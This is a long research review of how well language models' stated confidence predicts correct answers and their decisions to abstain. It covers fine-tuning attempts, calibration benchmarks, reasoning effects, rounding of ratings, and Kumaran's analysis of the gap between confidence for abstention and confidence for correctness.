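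These results depend on labelled questions from the same mixture as the test. Moon fitted the adjustment to some of the 500 questions and applied it to the others, in rotation. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the program answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. It also scored 0.071 points per question lower than the "I abstain" line. The same P(True) apparently meant a lower chance of being right on PopQA than on TriviaQA, so the program accepted too many wrong answers.

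In the other direction, the adjustment fitted on PopQA was too cautious for TriviaQA, but this excess caution did less harm. The program scored 0.104 more points per question than the line at a threshold of 0.5, and about the same at 0.75.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon also tried to teach the finished OLMo 3 7B model to apply a stated threshold by fine-tuning it on 2,276 trivia questions, each shown with several prompts. When a prompt stated a threshold, the correct response was the model's own answer if its adjusted P(True) was above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. For an answer with an adjusted P(True) of 0.7, the model was trained to answer at a threshold of 0.5 and to decline at 0.9. These were the only non-zero thresholds in training.

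The trained model answered 31% of the test questions at 0.5, 1% at 0.75 and none at 0.9, but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered the most. It had learned something about the two prompts it saw in training without learning what the number meant. This is partly because only 3.3% of the training questions had an answer as the target at 0.9, which made that prompt almost a plain instruction to decline.

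A second version trained at four thresholds (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) did better. Its coverage fell from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and its decisions almost never reversed. It also scored higher than always abstaining would at 0.4 and 0.6, which it hadn't seen in training. But it didn't pass the test Moon had set in advance, mainly because at new thresholds its decisions matched the training rule no better than they matched the rule for a neighbouring threshold. Moon trained this version only once and on more examples, so the improvement may not come from the additional thresholds alone.

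The training had made declining depend on the threshold to some extent, but a small, unrelated change in wording could still make both versions answer nearly every question. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, coverage at the 0.75 threshold jumped to about 93% in both.

Moon separately trained OLMo 3 to state its adjusted P(True) as a percentage, so that a program could apply the threshold to that number. Two of the three trained copies stated 29% for nearly every answer. Their average confidence was closer to their accuracy than before, but they had become like model A in the ten-question example.

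These failures don't occur in every model. When Moon repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B, the version trained to decline scored 0.088 on the penalty scale at the unseen threshold of 0.75, compared with −0.054 before training. The version trained to state its confidence used 14 different values, and applying the threshold to them gave a score of 0.074. Both results come from a single training run.

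Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty, so that no model had to adjust to a number in the prompt. Moon reports that at high penalties these models beat an external threshold, while a single model trained to read the penalty from the prompt responded only weakly to it.

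## How well does stated confidence predict correct answers?

In small models, stated confidence is often nearly useless for predicting whether an answer is correct. In some recent large models, it identifies wrong answers better than asking the question ten times and counting how often the replies agree. Its accuracy depends heavily on whether the model reasons before giving a rating. Many commercial models provide no other confidence value with a single reply, so a program that keeps only the answers above a confidence threshold is limited by how accurate the stated values are.

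### Early results that seem to conflict

In the first attempt, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each example contained a problem, GPT-3's own answer and GPT-3's percentage accuracy on that type of problem, so even a correct answer had a low percentage if the type was hard for GPT-3.

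They then tested the model on problems unlike those in training. The table gives the Brier score, where lower is better.

| Confidence measure | Questions with several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| The same number every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence was clearly the best predictor of correct answers on the first set, which includes questions such as "Name any prime number below 208". Token probability is less useful there because it is split among several right answers. On multiplication and division, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than token probability and no better than giving every answer the same confidence. The trained model also seemed to output only percentages that had appeared in its training examples.

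Tian and colleagues used chat models without extra training. They compared the models' stated probabilities with agreement among ten sampled replies, which they used as a substitute for token probabilities. These are the calibration errors for GPT-4. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions.

| GPT-4's confidence | TriviaQA | Science exams | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten replies | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
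| Stated number, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated number, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Stated phrase, one guess | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |

The paper's main finding is that stated confidence often halves the calibration error. GPT-4 needs one guess to halve the error on TriviaQA, but four on the other two sets. The finding doesn't hold for every model. Claude 1 had a higher error on the science questions when it stated a probability (0.265) than when the researchers counted replies (0.216).

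Stated confidence improved on agreement mostly in calibration. The area under GPT-4's curve of accuracy against coverage, which depends on how well confidence ranks the answers, was 0.937 for stated confidence and 0.950 for agreement on TriviaQA. TruthfulQA was an exception, with 0.622 for stated confidence and 0.462 for agreement.

A few weeks later, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported much worse results. It tested five models on eight sets of questions, from school maths to professional law, with a plain request for an answer and a confidence. GPT-4's average ECE was 0.180 and its AUROC was 0.627. GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.377 and an AUROC of 0.551, barely above chance. Most stated confidences were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%.

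These findings are compatible. Lin and colleagues trained their model to state probabilities, while the other two groups only prompted theirs. Tian and colleagues claimed only that stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement among replies. Agreement was far too high, so stated confidence could have half the error and still be poorly calibrated.

Calibration also depends on the choice of questions. A model that states 90% confidence or more for every answer looks well calibrated on questions it usually gets right and badly calibrated on questions it usually gets wrong. GPT-4 shows this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its ECE was 0.310 with the plain prompt. When Xiong and colleagues asked it to work step by step, it stated 100% confidence for every answer and got 93.6% right, which brought its ECE down to 0.064. The ECE fell because accuracy rose close to the stated confidence,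 but users still couldn't use that confidence to tell which 6.4% of answers were wrong.

### Reasoning before giving a rating

Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, in which they consider alternatives, check steps and backtrack. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six of these reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same models. All had about 32 billion parameters and rated their confidence in their answers using ten labelled classes. The reasoning models did better on every confidence measure in 33 of 36 comparisons.

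The table shows two of the pairs on TriviaQA and on NonambigQA, another set of short factual questions.

| Model | Long reasoning | TriviaQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | No | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 | Yes | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | No | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
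| R1-Distill-Qwen | Yes | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |

Higher accuracy doesn't explain this, because both reasoning models got fewer answers right than their counterparts on NonambigQA, yet their confidence was better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The separation was still poor on hard multiple-choice questions. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, R1-Distill-Qwen had an AUROC of only 0.537 and GLM-Z1 had 0.572.

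Yoon and colleagues tested which part of the reasoning helps by removing parts of what R1-Distill-Qwen had written on TriviaQA and asking the model again for its answer and confidence rating.

| Reasoning supplied | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
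| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Considering alternatives mattered most, while explicitly discussing confidence mattered little. Without hedges, the model became overconfident but ranked its answers better, mostly by rating them either 95% or 65%. GPT-4.1 edited the hedges and alternatives, so the edits may have changed other things too.

A model can benefit from long reasoning without special training. Adding three examples of long reasoning to GLM-4's prompt reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.029 and raised its AUROC from 0.631 to 0.796.

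Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied how much the same R1-Distill-Qwen model reasoned. They cut its reasoning off at a set length, or added "Wait," to make it continue. Their 270 questions mixed factual recall with mathematics. For comparison, they used semantic entropy, which takes ten short answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups.

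| Method | Tokens per question | Facts: accuracy | Facts: AUROC | Maths: accuracy | Maths: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, no reasoning | about 15 | 51% | 0.66 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Stated, after reasoning | about 220 | 53% | 0.84 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | about 180–240 | 47% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.86 |

The factual questions give the clearest evidence because reasoning made the ratings much more informative there while hardly changing accuracy. Over all 270 questions, AUROC rose from 0.56 without reasoning to 0.72 with about 220 tokens of reasoning and 0.851 with about 3,400.

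Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has to explore possible answers before it has any confidence to report. They gave only the reasoning text to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, and its uncertainty about the final answer predicted errors almost as well (0.841) as the first model's own ratings. But GPT-4o-mini may have been able to answer some of the questions without that text. The first model's AUROC of 0.66 on facts without any reasoning also suggests that it had some information about its accuracy from the start.

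More reasoning doesn't always help. When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait," to reasoning the model had already finished, they found no reliable further gain. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that certain phrases in the reasoning push confidence higher than accuracy warrants, and that inserting "Wait," or "Hmm," also affects confidence.

Confidence measured from token probabilities can become less useful when a model reasons before answering. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that this confidence rises after reasoning, especially when the model chooses a wrong option. By the time the model answers, its reasoning usually favours one option, so the next token is nearly certain whether or not the reasoning was sound.

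### Models from 2026

In the four-phase experiment, where the models weren't allowed to reason, stated confidence predicted correct answers with AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.60. Newer models' ratings are much better predictors in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which compares the ratings with agreement among ten replies.

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, ten replies | ECE, stated | ECE, ten replies |
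|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.117 | 0.075 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.809 | 0.734 | 0.076 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.814 | 0.786 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851 | 0.749 | 0.025 | 0.090 |

In three of the four models, a single confidence rating ranked the answers better than agreement among ten replies did. P(True), measured in two of the models, scored lower still, at about 0.70. Methods based on agreement fail when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, which might explain why the newer Gemini model's replies were less informative than the older one's.

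These AUROCs don't hold for all questions. In two other comparisons in the same paper, stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.617 and 0.748, and its ECE reached 0.391 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed fairly well calibrated throughout, with an ECE of at most 0.075.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of these had answers that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, which is what random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would earn. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

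A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. However, the Brier score also rewards getting more answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had stated that percentage as their confidence in every answer, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. By this comparison, the volunteer's confidence ratings added much more information than Gemini's, though only one person was tested.

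OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still rates its confidence in nearly every answer close to 100% in at least one setting. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models working as agents, which take several steps to find an answer. When the evidence was buried, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 of its 123 answers a rating of 90% or more. The ratings for those 118 answers averaged 98.4%, but only 81.4% of the answers were right. Four of the five answers with lower ratings were wrong, so a low rating was a useful warning, but only 4 of about 26 errors had one. Claude Fable 5's ratings were more spread out. It was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

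*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tests the newest models on a much harder task, naming the author of a text. Nearly all of them gave low confidence ratings.

| Model | Right | Average stated confidence | Wrong with a confidence of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 14.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% | 3.3% |
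| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% | 5.1% |

Opus 5.5's ratings also helped distinguish individual right answers from wrong ones. It gave 18.1% of its answers a confidence of 25% or more, and 76.2% of those were right, compared with about 4% of the rest. So a current model can use the low end of the scale. But this is one unusual task, so it is weak evidence of how the same models would rate answers to ordinary factual questions.

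### One estimate or several

Asking for several guesses usually lowers the stated probability of the best one, because the probabilities can't total more than 100%. This makes stated confidence more accurate when the model is overconfident, but can make it less accurate otherwise. In Tian and colleagues' results, asking for four guesses cut GPT-4's calibration error on science questions from 0.201 to 0.056 but raised it on TriviaQA from 0.024 to 0.041.

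Asking for several guesses can also improve how well a model's confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Across five of the datasets that Xiong and colleagues used, GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.564 when it reasoned step by step and gave one answer, and 0.652 when it listed several guesses. Sampling five reasoned replies and counting how often they agreed raised the AUROC to 0.730, but took five times as much computation.

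*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, October 2026) compares asking for one estimate with asking for several in more detail, though it concerns how probabilities change with new information, not whether answers are correct. Jhang gave models a short description and a hypothesis about it, then a sentence that human annotators had marked as making the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if the ground is wet and people carry umbrellas, it has probably rained, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes that less likely. Jhang asked for the probability before and after the new sentence in separate calls. One prompt asked for a single estimate, and another asked for five candidate estimates with weights, which Jhang averaged.

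Averaging five weighted estimates instead of using one reduced the share of replies at the ends of the scale by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points across all 15 set-ups, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. This matters for measuring updates because a model that starts at 100% can't go up. But in most set-ups, the averaged estimates also moved less in response to the new sentence. On 120 of the items, a local copy of Qwen3-8B moved an average of 18.9 points in the expected direction. Using five estimates instead of one reduced its share of replies at the ends of the scale by 25.4 percentage points and its movement by 6.7 points.

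Taking only the highest-weighted candidate preserved more of the movement in 14 of the 15 set-ups, so the averaging caused some of the loss. In 13 set-ups, introducing the new information with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned" reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points.

Nobody knows how far the probabilities in this study should have moved, so the study can't show which prompt gives better estimates. It does show that getting fewer extreme replies isn't necessarily an improvement, because the same change can hide differences that would otherwise appear in the model's replies.

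### Numbers, phrases and the timing of the rating

When GPT-4 stated its confidence in phrases instead of numbers, its calibration error was moderately lower on two of the three question sets and moderately higher on the third, TriviaQA. These results also depend on the probability that researchers assign to each phrase. When Tian and colleagues used the observed accuracy for each phrase instead of survey values, GPT-4's error on science questions fell from 0.148 to 0.028.

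Changing the format in which small models state their confidence can stop them from answering at all. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions. When the models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher, and AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. When they used ten labelled confidence classes, five of the seven answered correctly less than 5% of the time.

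The prompt probably caused this problem, rather than the classes. The models had to rate "the answer above" without reasoning or explanation, before there was any answer. Kumaran and colleagues used similar wording, but in a separate pass that included the model's earlier answer. Yoon and colleagues also used ten classes and did not have this problem, with larger models that reasoned first.

A confidence rating given before reasoning can only reflect how likely the model is to solve the problem, while one given afterwards can reflect whether the answer it reached is right. *CALIBER* (2026) trains the model to give both ratings, with a separate target for each. When the model has tried the same question twice, only the later rating can be used to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

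Yoon and colleagues asked models for an answer and a confidence rating at 11 points, from before they began reasoning to when they finished. In the reasoning models, calibration and ranking improved fairly steadily. The other models showed no consistent improvement, and some became worse calibrated.

### Why 90 and 95 keep coming up

Large models also reuse a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence in whole numbers from 0 to 100 on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Each model's three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 gave a rating of 95 to 42.1% of its answers and was right on 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 to 68.4% of its answers and was right on 79% of those. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

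The paper's figures for ranking are harder to trust. It reports an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But if 68.4% of answers share the top rating, and those answers are right 79% of the time compared with 78% for all answers, the AUROC can't be above about 0.57. The paper averages over three test sets, but this probably explains only part of the gap.

Dai and Wang also report that a 0–20 scale made ratings more informative than a 0–100 scale in every model they tested. The gains were modest, and the doubt about the ranking figures applies to them too. When they changed the scale to 60–100, the models' ratings stayed close to the top of the range.

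Repeated values limit what a user can do with the ratings. Suppose a model only gives ratings of 90%, 95% or 100%. A user who gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 10 for a wrong one should accept answers rated above 90.9%. For a user who loses 18 points for a wrong answer, the threshold is 94.7%. Both users accept the same answers, those rated 95% or 100%, although the second user needs to be more careful.

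In an Amazon study, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B classify film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model gave only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the classifications left an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. With so few values to use as thresholds, a user who wanted 98% had to move to the next one, which rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%.

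Moving from the lower threshold to the higher one excludes 140 reviews, all with the same stated confidence. Based on the published percentages, the model classified about 133 of them correctly. The user has to discard all 140 to remove about seven errors, because the ratings can't separate the errors from the correct answers.

The same gaps can distort comparisons between methods. Researchers often plot accuracy against the share of answers rejected and join the points with straight lines, as if the method had thresholds between them. Of the five methods that Merdjanovska and colleagues compared, agreement among four replies ranked first with straight lines but last with steps, which reflect the choices a user has.

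Their remedy uses the token probabilities of the digits in the rating. In place of the number that the model writes, it computes

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit is d) + Σ d × P(units digit is d),

with d running from 0 to 9. If the model writes "95" but gives the first digit an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, and is certain of the 5, the result is 72 + 16 + 5 = 93. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true.

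On the film reviews, using token probabilities increased the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630. The user could then reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the classifications instead of 39.7%. The method works only where the provider reveals token probabilities. It also adds little information about which answers are right, since AUROC across four classification tasks rose only from 0.661 to 0.670.

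## Does stated confidence track correctness or readiness to commit?

In the four-phase experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma's confidence ratings were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they were better than its token probabilities at predicting which questions it would later decline. In a single-author follow-up from June 2026, Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer and, to a lesser extent, how likely the answer is to be right.

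### Answer, rate, then decide

The experiment has three steps in separate calls:

- The model answers a question.
- It sees the question again with its answer, and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, using the ten labelled classes. The models that didn't reason also gave a number from 0 to 100 in a further call.
- It sees the question and its answer once more, without the rating, and chooses between giving the answer to the user and abstaining.

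The rating prompt doesn't mention the choice that follows, so the option to abstain can't affect the rating. The answer is also fixed, unlike in the four-phase experiment, so the model always decides about the answer it rated.

Kumaran first tested four models without reasoning: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B. The models answered four-option SimpleQA questions and ten-option science and maths questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder test. As before, Kumaran rescaled the token probabilities using separate questions.

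The standard prompt for the last step repeats the advice to be careful and the warning that some questions have no correct answer. A neutral version leaves both out. The four-phase experiment did not include this comparison. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o withheld 72% of its answers under the standard prompt and 35% under the neutral one. Gemma 3's rate fell from 68% to 46% and Gemma 4's from 15% to 3%, while Qwen's hardly changed (9% and 10%). All four models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones under both prompts.

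### The decision–truth gap

Kumaran compares how well a confidence measure predicts the decision with how well it predicts correctness, on the same questions:

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

The AUROC for abstention measures how well low confidence identifies the answers the model withholds. A gap of zero means the measure predicts correctness and abstention equally well. The results are for the cautious prompt and the ten classes. The gaps can differ by a few hundredths from the difference between the columns beside them because of rounding and slightly different calculations.

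| Model and questions | Stated: correctness | Stated: abstention | Stated: gap | Token: correctness | Token: abstention | Token: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.79 | +0.23 | 0.62 | 0.77 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA | 0.52 | 0.80 | +0.26 | 0.66 | 0.62 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.58 | 0.71 | +0.12 | 0.74 | 0.84 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3, SimpleQA | 0.55 | 0.65 | +0.10 | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.06 |
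| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.72 | +0.12 | 0.66 | 0.69 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.82 | +0.18 | 0.79 | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 0.76 | +0.14 | 0.73 | 0.74 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3, MMLU-Pro | 0.64 | 0.69 | +0.05 | 0.71 | 0.67 | −0.05 |

The gap ranges from +0.05 to +0.26 for stated confidence and from −0.06 to +0.14 for token-probability confidence. For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, high stated confidence predicts well that the model will commit to its answer but barely predicts that the answer is right.

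Stated confidence and token probability predict abstention about equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.73. Stated confidence is worse at predicting correctness, averaging 0.59 compared with 0.71 for token probability. So stated confidence has the larger gap between its two scores because it predicts correctness poorly, not because it predicts abstention unusually well. The gap is still informative, because a measure that was merely noisier should do worse at both.

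With the neutral prompt, the gaps for class ratings ranged from +0.04 to +0.41, so the cautious wording didn't create them. The gaps for ratings from 0 to 100 were less consistent. Under the cautious prompt, they were between +0.10 and +0.25 in six of the eight combinations of model and test, and slightly negative for the two Gemma models on MMLU-Pro. On that test, Gemma 4 rated 292 of the 296 answers for which it produced a usable number at 100, which left almost no variation to analyse.

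The rating and the decision are also similar tasks, which may explain some of the gap. In both, the model judges a finished answer, and the two prompts open with the same sentence. The token probability comes from the earlier step in which the model picked the answer. Kumaran didn't include P(True), which would help test whether the similarity matters because it also concerns a finished answer but uses token probabilities instead of a written rating.

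### Models that reason first

Kumaran then tested four reasoning models on SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and the hard questions in SuperGPQA. Kumaran gave the models their earlier reasoning both when they rated an answer and when they decided whether to commit to it. The gap for class ratings was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Model | SimpleQA | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA, hard | Humanity's Last Exam |
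|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.041 | +0.052 | +0.154 | +0.093 |
| Qwen 3 235B, reasoning | +0.155 | +0.183 | +0.266 | +0.160 |
| Kimi K2 Think | +0.126 | +0.179 | +0.200 | −0.078 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.075 | +0.186 | +0.171 | +0.245 |

Ratings can be useful for predicting correctness even when they predict abstention much better. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-OSS-120B's ratings had an AUROC of 0.77 for correctness, which is good by the standards of this literature, and 0.96 for abstention.

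Showing the reasoning in both prompts may have increased the gaps. If the reasoning contains a phrase such as "I'm not certain", that phrase may lead the model both to lower its rating and to withhold the answer. Leaving the reasoning out of one prompt would test this.

Some estimates are also imprecise. Kimi K2 abstained on about 18 MMLU-Pro questions (3.7%), and the 95% confidence interval for its gap on that benchmark runs from +0.055 to +0.305. For Gemini 3 Flash, the intervals on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro both include zero.

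Across all the models, question sets, prompts and rating formats, Kumaran reports 46 gaps for stated confidence, with a mean of +0.16. These aren't all independent tests, since 30 come from the four non-reasoning models rating the same answers in two formats and deciding under two prompts. A regression that allows for differences between models supported the same conclusion. So did the separate results for reasoning models, which had a median gap of +0.16.

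### Why an honest estimate would also have a gap

A positive gap doesn't by itself show that stated confidence tracks anything other than correctness. For example, a model might estimate its chance of being right on each of ten questions and withhold every answer it rates below 70%.

| Confidence | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong |
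| Decision | commit | commit | commit | commit | commit | abstain | abstain | abstain | abstain | abstain |

Every withheld answer has a lower rating than every committed one, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. The right answer has the higher rating in 17 of the 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC for correctness is 0.71. The gap is +0.29, although the model only estimated its accuracy and applied a threshold. The decision depends directly on the estimate, while correctness also depends on facts the model doesn't know.

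Kumaran recognises this objection and sets out two accounts. In the first, a rating is a noisy estimate of correctness. In the second, it also contains what Kumaran calls readiness to commit, a component that affects the decision but is unrelated to correctness. Both accounts predict a positive gap.

### Removing what the two measures share

To tell the accounts apart, Kumaran uses token-probability confidence as a stand-in for the model's evidence about the answer. Kumaran repeats a three-step analysis for each model and question set.

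First, a linear regression predicts the rating from the token probability:

stated confidence = a + b × token-probability confidence + remainder.

Second, Kumaran subtracts the rating the regression predicts from the rating the model gave, and keeps only the remainder. If the regression predicts 80% from an answer's token probability and the model gave 95%, the remainder is +15 points. Third, Kumaran tests whether the remainder predicts correctness and whether it predicts abstention.

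Kumaran argues that on the first account, the remainder is noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention. On the second, it should predict abstention but not correctness. The table shows the class ratings of the non-reasoning models before and after the subtraction.

| Model and questions | Variance shared with token probability | Correctness: rating | Correctness: remainder | Abstention: rating | Abstention: remainder |
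|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SimpleQA | 15.5% | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA | 3.6% | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 13.9% | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3, SimpleQA | 1.8% | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | 11.0% | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | 11.2% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 11.6% | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
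| Qwen 3, MMLU-Pro | 8.4% | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The part of the ratings that token probability didn't explain predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with a median of 0.49. Conversely, the part of token probability that the ratings didn't explain predicted correctness with a median of 0.69 and abstention with a median of 0.63. Kumaran concludes that token probability reflects evidence about the answer, which then affects the decision, while stated confidence includes a separate component that affects only the decision.

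The size of that part varies between models. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's remainder kept about 90% of the rating's power to predict abstention, measured as the distance from an AUROC of 0.5. GPT-4o's remainder kept 17% for class ratings and about half for ratings from 0 to 100. Most of the information in GPT-4o's class ratings about whether it would abstain was therefore also in its token probabilities.

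### Tied ratings distort the remainder

Several remainders have an AUROC for correctness below 0.5, which means that answers with a higher remainder tend to be less likely to be right. This reversal probably has a more ordinary explanation, though Kumaran treats it as strong evidence against the noisy-estimate account.

Many answers share the same rating, and within each group of tied ratings, the remainder ranks answers in exactly the reverse order of their token probabilities. Suppose the model rates two answers at 95%, with token probabilities of 90% and 60%, and b is 0.2. The regression predicts a rating 6 points higher for the first answer, so subtracting the prediction leaves that answer with the lower remainder. Since token probability is a fairly good guide to correctness, the remainder is worse than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones within these groups.

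This distortion is clear in the case where Gemma 4 rated nearly every answer at 100. Token probability had AUROCs of about 0.79 for correctness and 0.82 for abstention, while the remainder had 0.22 and 0.18, each close to one minus the corresponding value for token probability. Kumaran sets this case aside as degenerate, but the same distortion affects any set of ratings with many ties. It also lowers the AUROC for abstention, so the median of 0.64 may be too low.

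Another analysis in the study avoids the problem by putting both rating formats and token probability into one regression and measuring what each contributes that the others don't. For correctness, the unique contribution of token probability was 42% to 87% of what the regression explained, and that of the class ratings was only 0.2% to 13%. For abstention, the class ratings contributed more than token probability in seven of the eight combinations. This supports Kumaran's description of the ratings without relying on the reversal. In these models, the ratings add little to token probability when predicting correctness, but often add a good deal when predicting abstention.

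### Readiness or a mistaken estimate?

The subtraction can't separate readiness to commit from a mistaken estimate of correctness. Suppose two answers each have a 60% chance of being right given the evidence, but the model estimates 80% for one and 40% for the other. If it states these estimates as its confidence and commits only when they exceed 70%, it commits to the first answer and withholds the second. Subtracting 60% from each rating leaves +20 and −20 percentage points. These remainders predict the decisions perfectly, but they don't help identify the right answer because they are errors in the model's estimates.

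Kumaran attributes this pattern to a separate readiness component, but a noisy estimate of correctness could also produce it if the noise affects the decision as well as the rating. If the noise entered only when the model wrote its rating, the part of the rating unrelated to correctness wouldn't help predict the decision. The analysis is therefore good evidence against the view that the model acts on a sound estimate but reports it badly. The model could still be acting on a poor estimate and reporting it faithfully. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can count as confidence without being accurate, so the disagreement is partly about terms.

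An experiment could separate correctness from readiness to commit by varying the penalty for a wrong answer before asking the model to rate its confidence. A higher penalty should make the model less ready to answer, but shouldn't lower its estimated chance of being right. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, as expected of an estimate of correctness. But the models' decisions about whether to answer hardly changed either, so their readiness may not have changed.

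### How good a stand-in is token probability?

The subtraction also relies on token probability capturing the model's evidence. In the non-reasoning models, token probability had an AUROC for correctness of only 0.62 to 0.80. Any evidence it misses would stay in the remainder and might affect both the rating and the decision. But that evidence should also help predict correctness, and the ratings added little to that prediction.

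A month later, *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly what the token scores represent. The researchers gave models that accept images simple choices, such as which of two patches has the higher contrast, and measured the difference between the logits of the two answers. If this difference reflects noisy evidence, it should predict correctness even among equally difficult images. As the evidence gets stronger, it should also grow when the model is right and shrink when the model is wrong, because a model that misjudges an easy image should favor the wrong answer only slightly.

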